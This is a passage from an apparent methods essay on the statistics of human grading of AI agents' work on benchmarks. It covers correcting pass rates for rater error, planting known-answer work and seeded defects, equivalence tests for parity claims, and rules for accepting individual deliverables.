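| Three, correlation of 1 | 4.7% | 38.7% |

When the true rate is 2%, raising the correlation between raters' errors from 0 to 0.5 makes the majority vote less accurate. But it also raises agreement between two raters from 94% to 97% and doubles kappa from 0.33 to 0.66, so a benchmark designer who looked only at kappa would choose the less accurate panel.

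If we know the error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting a pass rate for rater error works well for high pass rates and badly for low ones. Suppose we believe specificity, the share of unacceptable work that raters fail, is 0.95 when it is really 0.97. The correction changes an observed 38.7% to 39.6%, close to the true 41%, but it changes an observed 4.7% to −0.3%. No level of agreement is therefore enough to support an absolute pass rate. Researchers also have to measure the share of unacceptable work that raters pass, and that share has to be well below the pass rate.

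The formula also shows why rankings are safer to trust than scores. If raters make errors at the same rates on two agents' work, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.87, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. The order can change if raters mistake one agent's bad work for good more often than the other's.

### Planting work with a known answer

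Sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from agreement alone, because they compare grades with the truth. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff considers accuracy against a trusted standard stronger evidence than agreement between people, but says such standards are rarely available except for testing small samples. Benchmark designers can create a trusted standard for a small sample themselves.

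Benchmark designers can measure raters' sensitivity, the share of good work that they pass, by hiding professionals' work that a client has already accepted among the agents' work. On the Remote Labor Index, raters already see one professional's version as the reference, so the designers would need to get a second professional's version and present it as an agent's.

Study designers can measure specificity, the share of unacceptable work that raters fail, by adding faults to acceptable work and counting how often raters fail it. Each fault is one that any client would reject, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet or a misplaced wall in a floor plan. If raters catch all of 60 such defects, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share they miss is about 5%. That limit is low enough when 41% of the work passes, but not when 2% does, because missed defects could then account for every pass.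 To lower the limit to 1%, raters would have to catch all of about 300 defects.

The designers should send this planted work to a full panel and count the panel's mistakes, because that count will include the effect of any correlation between raters. They should also copy faults that agents really produce, such as a generated image in place of a 3D model, because raters who catch every misplaced wall might still miss these. Seeded defects only measure specificity for the types of fault that someone thought to plant.

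The merged human fixes in METR's study served as hidden human deliverables. Dividing by their 68% acceptance rate turns an agent's acceptance rate of 34%, for example, into an adjusted score of 50%. We can see what this adjustment does by dividing both sides of the misclassification formula by sensitivity:

observed rate / sensitivity = true rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity) / sensitivity

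The division removes the effect of wrongly rejected work if maintainers reject good AI fixes as often as good human ones, but it enlarges the effect of wrongly accepted work. Suppose maintainers wrongly accept 10% of bad fixes. The agent with an adjusted score of 50% would then have 41% acceptable fixes, and an agent with no acceptable fixes would get an adjusted score of 15%. METR's maintainers reviewed only fixes that had passed automated tests, which probably made such mistakes less common, but METR didn't plant any defects to measure how often they happened.

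The adjustment also assumes that all the human fixes were still good enough to merge. If only 80% of them met the projects' current standards, the maintainers' sensitivity was 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85, and the agent's 34% should be adjusted to 40%. METR's intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the 68% human rate. Varying that rate across its 95% interval would give the agent an adjusted score anywhere from about 43% to 63%.

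Reading METR's figure simply as a comparison with human fixes avoids most of these problems. An adjusted score of 50% means that maintainers accepted the agent's fixes half as often as they accepted human fixes that their projects had already merged. That is useful to know even if we don't know how many fixes were truly acceptable.

### Claiming parity with professionals

When an agent wins about half of its comparisons with professionals, it may be as good as they are, or the raters may be unable to tell better work from worse, because raters who chose at random would give any agent a score of about 50%.

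Less extreme grading errors also make a weaker agent look closer to parity than it is. Suppose an agent's work is better than the professional's on 30% of tasks and worse on the rest. If raters pick the better deliverable 90% of the time, the agent wins 34% of comparisons. If they pick it 75% of the time, the agent wins 40%. If there were no ties and raters erred independently, GDPval's 70.8% agreement between raters would correspond to about 82% accuracy, and the agent would win 37%.

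Ties make a score harder to trust when a benchmark counts them as successes. A rater who called every comparison a tie would give the agent a score of 100% for "wins or ties". Counting each tie as half a win would lower the score to 50%, but that still wouldn't be evidence that the work is equally good.

A common mistake is to claim parity because a score doesn't differ significantly from 50%. With few enough tasks, almost no score does. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before grading starts, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that they would consider unimportant. They can claim parity only if the whole 90% interval for the score falls within the margin. (Using a 90% interval limits the chance of a false claim to 5%, because the researchers test each end of the margin separately.)

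One test of whether an agent matches professionals is whether the whole interval around its score, with ties counted as half, falls between 45% and 55%. For an agent that scores 48%, the illustrative standard errors from the earlier comparison of tasks and raters give an interval of 43.7% to 52.3% with 220 tasks and three raters each, so the agent fails. With one rating on each of 1,320 tasks, the interval is 45.7% to 50.3%, and the agent passes. An agent whose true score is 50% would need about 510 tasks with three raters each, or 860 with one, to have an 80% chance of passing.

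The researchers have to set the margin in advance because they could otherwise choose one to fit almost any result. Its size depends on who will use the score. A company replacing a contractor might accept a margin of five points, while a hospital might not.

An equivalence test protects against small samples, but raters who chose at random would still pass it if they graded enough work. The researchers also need to show that raters can detect differences that matter, which they can do by asking raters to choose between a professional's report and a copy with a serious error deliberately added. If raters choose the intact report only 53% of the time, an agent could make an equally serious error in every report and still score 47%, within the five-point margin. Raters must choose the intact report nearly every time before a score near 50% is good evidence that the agent's reports rarely contain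 such errors.

### Accepting one deliverable

A company that receives a floor plan from an agent has to decide whether to send it to a client. Passing a bad plan is usually worse than rejecting a good one, so the company needs to know how many passed deliverables are bad. Kappa doesn't measure this. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that it is hard to tell from kappa how precise a single observation is.

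For the same imaginary raters, we can use the misclassification formula to calculate what share of the work they pass is bad. That share depends heavily on how often the agent produces acceptable work.

| Rule for passing the plan | Acceptable work rejected | Bad share of passed work if 2% is acceptable | Bad share of passed work if 41% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater passes it | 10% | 62% | 4.6% |
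| Two of three pass it, independent errors | 3% | 12% | 0.4% |
| Two of three pass it, correlation of 0.5 | 6% | 46% | 2.4% |
| Both of two pass it, independent errors | 19% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Both of two pass it, correlation of 0.5 | 15% | 47% | 2.5% |

If errors are independent, requiring two raters to agree lets through less bad work than a majority of three and takes fewer ratings, but it rejects about a fifth of the good plans. That may be a good trade if a professional can quickly redo a rejected plan and a wrong wall would be expensive. If errors are correlated, the two rules differ much less, and a different kind of check will help more than another rater. Measuring the walls against the original drawing, for example, would catch errors that raters miss when they only look at the pictures.

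If the company averages grades instead of counting votes, a reasonable target is 0.90, the minimum reliability for judging individuals. Reaching it would take 14 raters who each have a reliability of 0.40, so a panel of three isn't a safe basis for releasing an important deliverable without further checks.

### What each use requires

In the table below, entries marked E rest on a study or calculation, and those marked J rest mostly on judgement. The evidence for rating each deliverable once and having the same raters grade both agents comes from machine translation, so it may apply less well to long professional projects. For every use, benchmark designers should also regrade a random sample and publish the agreement between individual raters.

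| | Ranking two agents | Estimating the acceptable share | Claiming parity | Accepting one deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater pool** | The same raters for both agents (E) | Experts, except for obviously broken files (J) | Experts in the occupation who don't know which work is AI's (J) | Experts who can open and test the files (J) |
| **Format** | A choice between deliverables (J), or a scale of up to seven grades (E) | Pass or fail against a client's standard (J) | A choice between the agent's and the professional's work, with ties as half (J) | Must-pass checks, then an overall judgement (J) |
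| **Ratings** | One per deliverable, on as many tasks as possible (E) | Three per deliverable (J) | For a five-point margin, about 510 tasks with three ratings or 860 with one (J, as the variances are illustrative) | At least two raters, who must both pass it (J) |
| **Statistic** | The gap between scores, with a 95% interval (E) | The pass rate, corrected for sensitivity and specificity (E) | A 90% interval that lies within a margin set in advance (E) | The share of passed work that is bad, with an upper limit (E) |
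| **Checks** | Swapped labels, to detect a preference for one agent (J) | Hidden human deliverables, plus 60 seeded defects if many deliverables pass and 300 if few do (E) | Professional work with seeded errors, compared with intact copies (J) | Seeded defects of the most harmful kinds (J) |
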